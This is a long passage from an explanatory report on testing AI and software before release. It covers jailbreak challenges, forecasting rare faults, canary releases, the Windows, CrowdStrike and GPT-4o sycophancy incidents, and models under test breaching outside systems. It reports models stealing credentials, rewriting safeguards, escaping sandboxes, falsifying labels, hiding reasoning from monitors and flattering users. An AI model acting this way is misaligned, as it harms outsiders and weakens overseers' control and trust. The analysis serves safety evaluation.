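The formula assumes that uses in the trial are a random sample of uses after launch, which is rarely true because testers volunteer or the developer picks them. Suppose that one in 50 of Larch's public requests is in Yoruba, and that Larch gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100 answers in that language. The overall rate of this fault is one in 5,000, so a random sample of 100,000 public requests would contain about 20 cases, but a beta in which nobody writes Yoruba would contain none, however long it ran.

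Requests from the same person are also not independent. If a fault depends on something about the user, such as the files on their computer, 50 requests from one tester are closer to one trial than to 50. Larch's 100,000 clean requests might count as only 2,000 trials, and the ceiling would be 0.15% instead of 0.003%.

Even a perfectly representative trial becomes dated, because people find new uses for a system once they know what it can do, and companies add functions. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is considering offering birth control. Utah could learn very little about either from a clean record on today's acne patients. The state has some protection because its agreement limits Nolla to the services in its proposal, and any amendment needs every party's signature. A company that runs a general chatbot can't limit its users to a list of uses in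 this way.

Attackers pose a different problem because they search for faults. An ordinary user has roughly the same small chance of hitting a fault with each request, but an attacker learns from each attempt, so the chance of success rises with effort. A skilled attacker might need only a few days to find a flaw that ordinary users would meet once in a billion requests, and that ordinary use in a limited release would be unlikely to reveal. Developers therefore have to let people attack the system to learn how well it resists attack.

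### Anthropic's two trials of the same idea

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company twice tested safety classifiers designed to block dangerous scientific knowledge. In each test, participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
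| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Classifiers | A prototype | An updated version that refused fewer harmless requests |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Highest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one on the borderline |

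For the first five days of the public challenge, nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have recorded no complete success among hundreds of participants. If successes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would have been under 1%. The late cluster is consistent with participants learning as they went, though the format also contributed, since they had to work through the levels in order.

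The evidence that the public found what invited experts had missed is weak, because Anthropic changed the system between the trials. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic says the updated version was about as robust as the prototype in automated tests, where it let through 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic attacks, compared with 86% for a model without classifiers. But those attacks were a fixed set that didn't adapt to the system's responses, so the updated version may have been somewhat weaker against people.

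The difference could also be luck. At a rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a trial of 3,000 hours would have about a 44% chance of finding none. That calculation treats hours of attack as independent, which they aren't, but it illustrates how easily the same rate could produce either zero successes or one. Even on its own, the invited trial's result of zero was compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

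Two features of the public challenge made attacking easier than it would be in practice. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them. But real attackers aren't limited to a week, and they have no reason to report a success.

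The most useful result of these trials is an estimate of how much effort it takes to break the defences. Before the challenge, Anthropic could say that thousands of hours of invited attacks had failed against an earlier version. Afterwards, it knew that a motivated crowd could get through the newer one in under a week, given quick feedback and no repairs to the defences. That is much more informative than a fault rate, and an invited trial can produce the same kind of estimate if it is long enough and pays well enough. Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits human testing of the successor system to red-teamers with operational support from the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and thanks British and American government institutes for attacking various versions.

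### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen yet

Deliberate attacks don't help much with faults that are simply rare, and most developers cannot run a trial with a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to get more information from a small trial. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses today may succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. The paper uses the term "elicitation probability" for the share of answers to one request that show the bad behaviour. Even when a trial produces no harmful answers, this measure can distinguish requests that came close to producing one from requests that came nowhere near it.

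Their forecast works as follows.

1. Collect a sample of requests, for example 1,000, from the kind of use the model will meet after launch.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values.
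4. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each is in the sample. The highest of 1,000 is a one-in-1,000 request, the tenth highest is a one-in-100 request, and so on.
5. Fit a straight line through these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other. If S is the share of requests that score above a given value, the line is ln S = a × score + b.
6. Extend the line. To forecast the worst request among n, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(ln n + b)/a.
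7. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, gives reasons to expect one in the far tail of many distributions. A straight line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 request to Larch has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the one-in-1,000 request has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it will lose a quarter of its value with each further tenfold increase.

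| Number of requests | Exponent | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

If the worst of 1,000 requests in a trial fails once in 1,000 attempts, the trial would most likely show no failures. According to the forecast, the company should expect a million requests to include one that fails about once in 20 attempts. Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests. They use the detection formula again, but each request has its own p, so they multiply the different values of 1 − p together. This chance can be high even when no single request is very dangerous.

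To test the method, the researchers used a model without refusal training to write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and checked them against the larger sets. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from only 900, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

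That is still better than the obvious alternative of fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The bell curve's average error was a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the errors to worry about, because they could lead a developer to wrongly conclude that it is safe to launch.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full answers to each of 10,000 requests and looked for any answer containing a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions.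 When no instructions in the sample made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the worst case were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for forecasts using the bell curve.

The method accounts for the larger number of requests after a launch, but not for other differences between a launch and a trial. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, and their simulated attackers never adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, while a popular chatbot answers billions. A forecast based on ten data points can also change a lot if one of them is unusual.

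Even so, the method makes a smaller closed beta useful. A developer that only waits for faults needs an enormous beta, but one that collects realistic requests and runs each of them hundreds of times may need only a few thousand requests for a rough forecast. It can also keep updating the forecast after launch, as real traffic replaces the sample.

### Replaying old work with a new model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a period of restricted use by its own staff. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model 54,218 tasks that employees had earlier given to older models in Codex, its coding agent, to see what the new model would do, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

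For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last step and asked the new model to carry out that step. Another AI model simulated the tools the agent would normally use, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace, so nothing reached real systems. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. An automated monitor rated every result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

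Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

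A replay like this is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real work. OpenAI checked this by showing a judge model pairs of original and replayed tasks and asking which was real. The judge chose the Astra replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra also referred to being evaluated in 9.6% of its replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra's advantage over Sol was about the same.

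A more serious doubt concerns the monitor, which judged misalignment by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement is probably real, but this replay can't show that misbehaviour fell by as much as half. It also can't show how Astra's own choices build up over a long piece of work, because each replay covers only the last step of a task that earlier models had begun.

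Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would mean that an action was part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, 100 million tasks would include more than 5,000 of them, even if the monitor never missed one. OpenAI appropriately calls the replay an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety outside it, because customers use the model differently from employees. Its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) reports the halving without that warning.

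The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Without instructions on whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). With instructions that more explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer could replay ordinary employee tasks for a long time without encountering that situation.

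Apollo Research, which had three days with a near-final version of Astra, found a rarer fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to expose the fault in Sol, but they would have had about an 84% chance of missing it in Astra. As models improve, testers need far more runs to find the failures that remain. More runs alone won't settle whether Astra is aligned, however, because it mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

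## How quickly problems surface and can be reversed

Some faults get past every trial, and the harm they do after launch depends partly on how long users stay exposed to them. That time has four parts:

- occurrence, until the fault first happens to somebody
- reporting, until somebody tells the developer
- diagnosis, until the developer understands what is wrong
- protection, until the fault can no longer hurt users

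Problems surface sooner with a larger audience because the system handles more requests. Suppose Larch deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 requests. The 2,000 people in its closed beta send 20,000 requests a day in total, so the first such error would take five days on average to appear. With ten million public users sending 100 million requests a day, it would take about a minute and a half.

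A larger audience doesn't shorten the other three intervals in the same way. More victims means more people who might report the fault, but a popular product also attracts far more unrelated complaints, which someone has to sort through. Diagnosis depends on the engineers, and protection depends on how a fix reaches users. If these three intervals add up to two days in either setting, the beta testers would lose 0.4 more files on average and the public would lose 2,000. The public release brings the first deletion 5,000 times sooner, but each hour of delay after that also deletes 5,000 times as many files. A big launch is therefore a good way to find faults only if the developer can react quickly or each case does little harm.

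### How a canary release works

In a canary release, a developer sends a software change to a small share of users first and watches for faults before continuing. If it finds one, it can roll users back to the earlier version. According to Google's guide for engineers, *Canarying Releases*, most of the company's incidents begin with a change to software or its settings.

1. The developer picks a share of users, such as 5%, to receive the new version. The group must be large enough, and the test long enough, to cover the normal range of requests. A test at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load.
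2. Everyone else stays on the old version and serves as the comparison group. Google warns against simply comparing the service before and after a change, because people may use it differently on a Monday than at the weekend.
3. The developer chooses a few measures that indicate real trouble for users, such as failed requests or slow answers, and records them separately for each group. If the new version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the failure rate of the whole service rises by about one percentage point, which could pass for noise.
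4. The developer sets a stopping threshold, which is how much worse than the comparison group the new version may do.
5. If the new version crosses the threshold, the developer rolls it back. Otherwise the developer gives it to a larger share of users and compares the groups again.

Amazon Web Services' cloud guidance, *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, recommends that rollback start automatically when conditions the developer defined in advance are met. This saves time and stops a team that wants to launch from explaining away a bad result.

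Suppose Larch's company sends a new version to a canary group of 1% of its public traffic, or about 42,000 requests an hour. The old version fails one request in 1,000, so the company expects about 42 failures an hour if the new version is no worse. It sets its threshold at 61, three standard deviations higher, because chance alone would rarely push the count above that. A version that failed twice as often would produce about 83 failures an hour and would almost certainly cross the threshold in the first hour. But a version that wiped a customer's database once in a million requests would wipe about one a day in the canary group, and the count would look normal because the group already has about 1,000 ordinary failures a day.

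A canary release limits the damage done after a fault is detected, while engineers look for the cause and withdraw the change. With Larch's file-deleting fault, a further two days would delete 20 files in a release to 1% of users, compared with 2,000 in a full release. However, the first deletion would take 100 times as long to appear, and the smaller release doesn't reduce the number of victims needed to reveal the fault. If the company has to see 20 deleted files before it can tell that something is wrong, 20 people will lose files in either case.

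### The Windows update that deleted files

As a precaution, Microsoft first offered its October 2018 update to Windows 10 only to people who clicked "check for updates". Some of them lost the contents of folders such as Documents and Pictures, and the company paused the release after two days. According to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), users reported lost data in one of every 10,000 installations.

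Microsoft introduced the fault while trying to remove empty duplicate folders, which an earlier update had created and users had complained about. Windows lets people move their Documents folder to another drive, and some who did so left files in the old location. The new code, combined with another change, deleted these old folders along with the files in them. Counting crashes during a canary release would probably not have revealed the problem, because the computers kept working.

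Members of Microsoft's preview programme, the Windows Insiders, had reported the problem as early as three months before, and the technology site OnMSFT reproduced a sample of their reports. Fortune (2018) attributed Microsoft's failure to act to the small number of people affected. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gives a different explanation, based on unnamed sources. Engineers saw the reports, but for two years they had received a few each month from people who thought an update had deleted their files. Those people had been looking at a temporary account, and their files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this, so the engineers assumed the new reports were about the same harmless problem.

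If that version of events is right, the problems appeared and were reported quickly, but the engineers misdiagnosed them. More preview users would have produced more reports, but the engineers might have misread those too. Asking a few of the people who complained which account they were using could have separated the two problems. Microsoft had another early warning in 2022, when people in India reported odd behaviour from a Bing chatbot before its wider launch.

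Microsoft responded by letting preview users rate a problem's severity, so that a few serious reports could stand out among many minor ones. Windows Central expected many people to exaggerate, which seems likely, but sorting through exaggerated reports of lost files does less harm than overlooking real ones.

Microsoft re-released the update on 13 November. It acknowledged in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) that it was still looking for better ways to detect serious faults that produce few reports. More than 700 million devices were then running Windows 10 each month. At one report per 10,000 installations, a full release would have led to about 70,000 reports of lost data, although this estimate may be too high if people who seek out updates early are also more likely to have rearranged their folders. The slow initial release prevented most of that damage, even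 though Microsoft had missed three months of warnings.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out new instructions for detecting suspicious behaviour, and computers began to crash. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the instructions 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but they had already reached Windows computers that were online and running a recent version of its software. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute before the withdrawal.

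Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received the file, but it did little for those that had already crashed, because the file was on their disks. GeekWire reported that the repair involved starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the file. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal. The company had diagnosed the problem well enough to withdraw the update in little over an hour, so nearly all the delay came from repairing the affected machines.

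CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests missed this because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the software never read the missing value. Four earlier sets of instructions had also worked on customers' machines, but no number of successful runs with the wildcard would have revealed the fault. On 19 July, new instructions required a specific value in the 21st place, and the software read past the end of its data.

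A small canary release would almost certainly have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update. The crash was obvious and didn't depend on a rare combination of settings, so even 1,000 machines should have been enough. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't apply these stages to the detection instructions, which it classed as configuration data rather than code, even though they could also crash a computer. Developers of AI systems can make the same mistake, since a change to a model's standing instructions can look minor beside a new model. xAI's July 2025 failure with Grok began with a change of that kind.

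CrowdStrike had reason to hurry, because customers stay exposed to a new type of attack until their computers can detect it. A staged release of an urgent defence could leave most of them unprotected for hours. But this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. The company has since added canary testing and now releases such updates to successive "rings" of customers, waiting after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the updates.

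### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI ran a small-scale comparison before updating GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version passed, but after release it proved so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

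The fullest public accounts are OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Together they describe four kinds of evidence that OpenAI had before launch.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
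| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Comparison with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Something seemed slightly off |

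The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI would still have known about the problem.

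OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well. Its measurements were favourable, while the concerns came from the impressions of a few specialists, and it had no sycophancy score to quantify those impressions. Its rules also favoured launching, since the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned misuse, and an unpleasant personality didn't count as a safety failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

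OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users started complaining almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, because a sudden switch could have caused new faults. Changing the instructions was faster than the rollback but had less effect, because a model's behavior depends more on its training.

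With a larger audience, this fault occurred sooner and people also reported it sooner. Someone in a private comparison may simply be pleased to hear that their idea is brilliant. Once people post their conversations and see that ChatGPT calls everyone's ideas brilliant, they joke about the praise and then complain about it. That may explain why the public objected within hours to a model that the earlier group had liked.

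### Why users can reward a harmful answer

During training, OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave ChatGPT's answers. It believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The comparison before launch judged the model by the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, so the comparison was a poor check on the training's effects.

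Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to exploit quirks in human evaluators without improving the answers. Chatbot users usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, when they can tell whether it was pleasant but not yet whether it was good advice about leaving a job or stopping a medicine. A developer who counts return visits as success can't tell from that count whether daily users find the system useful or are becoming dependent on it.

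Averages also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a more flattering version of Larch raises the share of answers people approve of from 80% to 84%, but seriously harms one user in 2,000 by encouraging a delusion. A comparison with 10,000 users would clearly show the rise in approval. About five of those users would be seriously harmed, but they might be among the most enthusiastic about the new version. A larger comparison would make the company more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the new version is better.

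User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they are much better at catching answers that annoy people than answers that please and harm them. To detect harmful answers that users like, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as clinicians' judgements of sampled conversations or a follow-up with users some weeks later.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

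OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to improve its user comparisons. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user measurements looked good. In some cases, it would add an opt-in alpha phase for people who wanted to give early feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score in offline tests fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early comparisons on real traffic, the kind of test that had misled it in April, when this measure was missing. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

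OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may have learned partly to score well on that measure. Outside tests provide some reassurance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

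The promise about smaller updates also has some support. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives test results for the change, including results from a new set of tests for emotional reliance.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now keep its most important promise, to let a bad behaviour score stop a launch. The system card's discussion of sycophancy gives no score that would have blocked GPT-5. The model improved on every sycophancy measure, so its launch didn't test the promise. The real test will be a version that users love but the specialists distrust. OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

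### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback doesn't fully fix a problem that the earlier version shares. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The more extreme flattery lasted a few days, but a milder form remained in the default model for months.

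There had been warnings about that milder form as well. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the team that investigated misuse was searching for problems like fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and the company was not yet checking conversations for signs of distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how much of the harm sycophancy caused, and few of them can be due to an update that was live for less than a week. They suggest the complaints about silly business ideas reached OpenAI much faster than the serious cases did.

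Dependence on a chatbot can outlast the version that encouraged it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may use it more. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that ChatGPT could be friendly again. Withdrawing a model can therefore distress the people the withdrawal was meant to protect, and their objections give the developer a reason to restore the old behaviour.

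Other harms are permanent for simpler reasons. Microsoft offered to help people recover their deleted files but couldn't guarantee success. If Larch showed one customer's records to another, a rollback would prevent further leaks, but the second customer would already have read the records. Google notes that its method for calculating the impact of a canary release counts failed requests but not incidents such as data leaks. The share of users in the first stage limits how many people such incidents permanently harm, while even a fast rollback can't help those already affected.

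The flaw that a published jailbreak exploits may be older than the latest update, in which case returning to the previous version would not fix it. The developer would then have to build a new defence while attackers tried the same method on other companies' models.

Developers should use a lower stopping threshold for irreversible faults. If answers are slow, they can reasonably wait until the difference from the comparison group is too large to be chance. For deleted files or leaked records, one credible report should be enough to pause the release while somebody investigates. That would cause some false alarms, but a pause delays the release by a few hours, and in a canary release most users would still be on the old version.

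## Internal use, closed betas and trusted testers

An unreleased system can still harm people outside the company that built it. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name at the time.

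According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the breach. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. As with Microsoft's file-deleting update, people received the warning in time but misjudged it.

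The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest run was in April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the earliest went undetected for about three months because nobody had read the right logs. The two organisations Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed the incidents either.

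Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where the models' own aims or dispositions would be at fault. That explanation covers only part of the evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and it carried on. An internal research model reached the same conclusion and stopped by itself, but only after it had broken in.

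Both companies ran these tests without the safeguards used in their public products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI believes that its public safeguards would have prevented its incident, and Anthropic says the same about its own. If they are right, these models posed more danger to outsiders in the laboratory than the public versions would have. The exposure estimate for Larch would not have included this danger, because it starts from the number of hostile users and these tests had none. The European Commission has since reportedly asked both companies how they contain models under test.

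Ordinary work inside a company can also reach outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In a limited internal trial, staff asked it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model followed the contest's rules instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its method publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The method was harmless, but a trade secret or a customer's data would have been just as hard to take back.

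OpenAI paused staff access to that model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. By July, it had gone several weeks without seeing any serious evasion of the new safeguards. OpenAI presents this as a success for starting with a small audience, which is mostly right, because its earlier tests had missed these failures and a larger audience would have encountered them more often.

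### The pause, and a check before staff get the model

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Forlini calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

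The partial pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Work on customer products and some other research continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to extend its monitoring, which had focused on the work the company considered riskiest. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't,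 they are expected to pause the work.

Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, whereas previously they apparently needed a reason to stop it. This is an improvement, and it resembles the low stopping threshold that suits irreversible faults in a public release. The rule would not help if the staff wrongly convinced themselves that an alert was harmless.

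OpenAI also now requires a new model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it. In the process OpenAI describes for Astra, the company then restricts use for a period before making the model more widely available internally as a coding agent.

Anthropic had introduced a similar check in February for Claude Mythos Preview. Previously, staff could start using a new model as soon as it had passed the tests run during training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept this model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The testers replayed a week of real requests from staff, tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and looked for signs that it was hiding its abilities. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

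The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. One reason is that a one-day check can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses during internal use. Even at exactly that rate, testers would need about 30,000 realistic responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic also found it hard to simulate very long tasks, and recognised that keeping the group small to limit the danger also limited the variety of work the model was given.

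A 24-hour check can therefore catch a blatantly unsafe model but little else. OpenAI's additional period of restricted use makes sense for this reason, provided someone reads the logs. Anthropic intends to keep its check and rehearse it on earlier versions of each model.

### How closed releases began

OpenAI did much to establish the practice of closed release, and it changed its method each time. With GPT-2 in 2019, it released smaller versions of the model before larger ones. When it released the full version that November, it summarised what it and its partners had learned. People in a Cornell University survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about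 95% of the largest model's output, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Most of these findings came from studies of what people might do with the model, because OpenAI couldn't see how they used downloaded copies.

OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3, a hosted model that it offered in a private beta from June 2020. It ended the waiting list in November 2021. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* that it had worried most about political disinformation, but that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. Most of the period it reviewed fell within the beta. This difference between expected and observed misuse is the best historical argument for a closed beta, because nobody can list every bad use in advance.

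OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 to a small group of users in April 2022 and put others on a waiting list. In May, it reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Its systems had flagged 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations, or roughly one in 7,000 of these images. That rate leaves out violations the systems missed, and people who had waited for an invitation had a reason to follow the rules. After early users reported that the images were biased, the company also changed how DALL-E 2 depicted people. OpenAI removed the waiting list in September.

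### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

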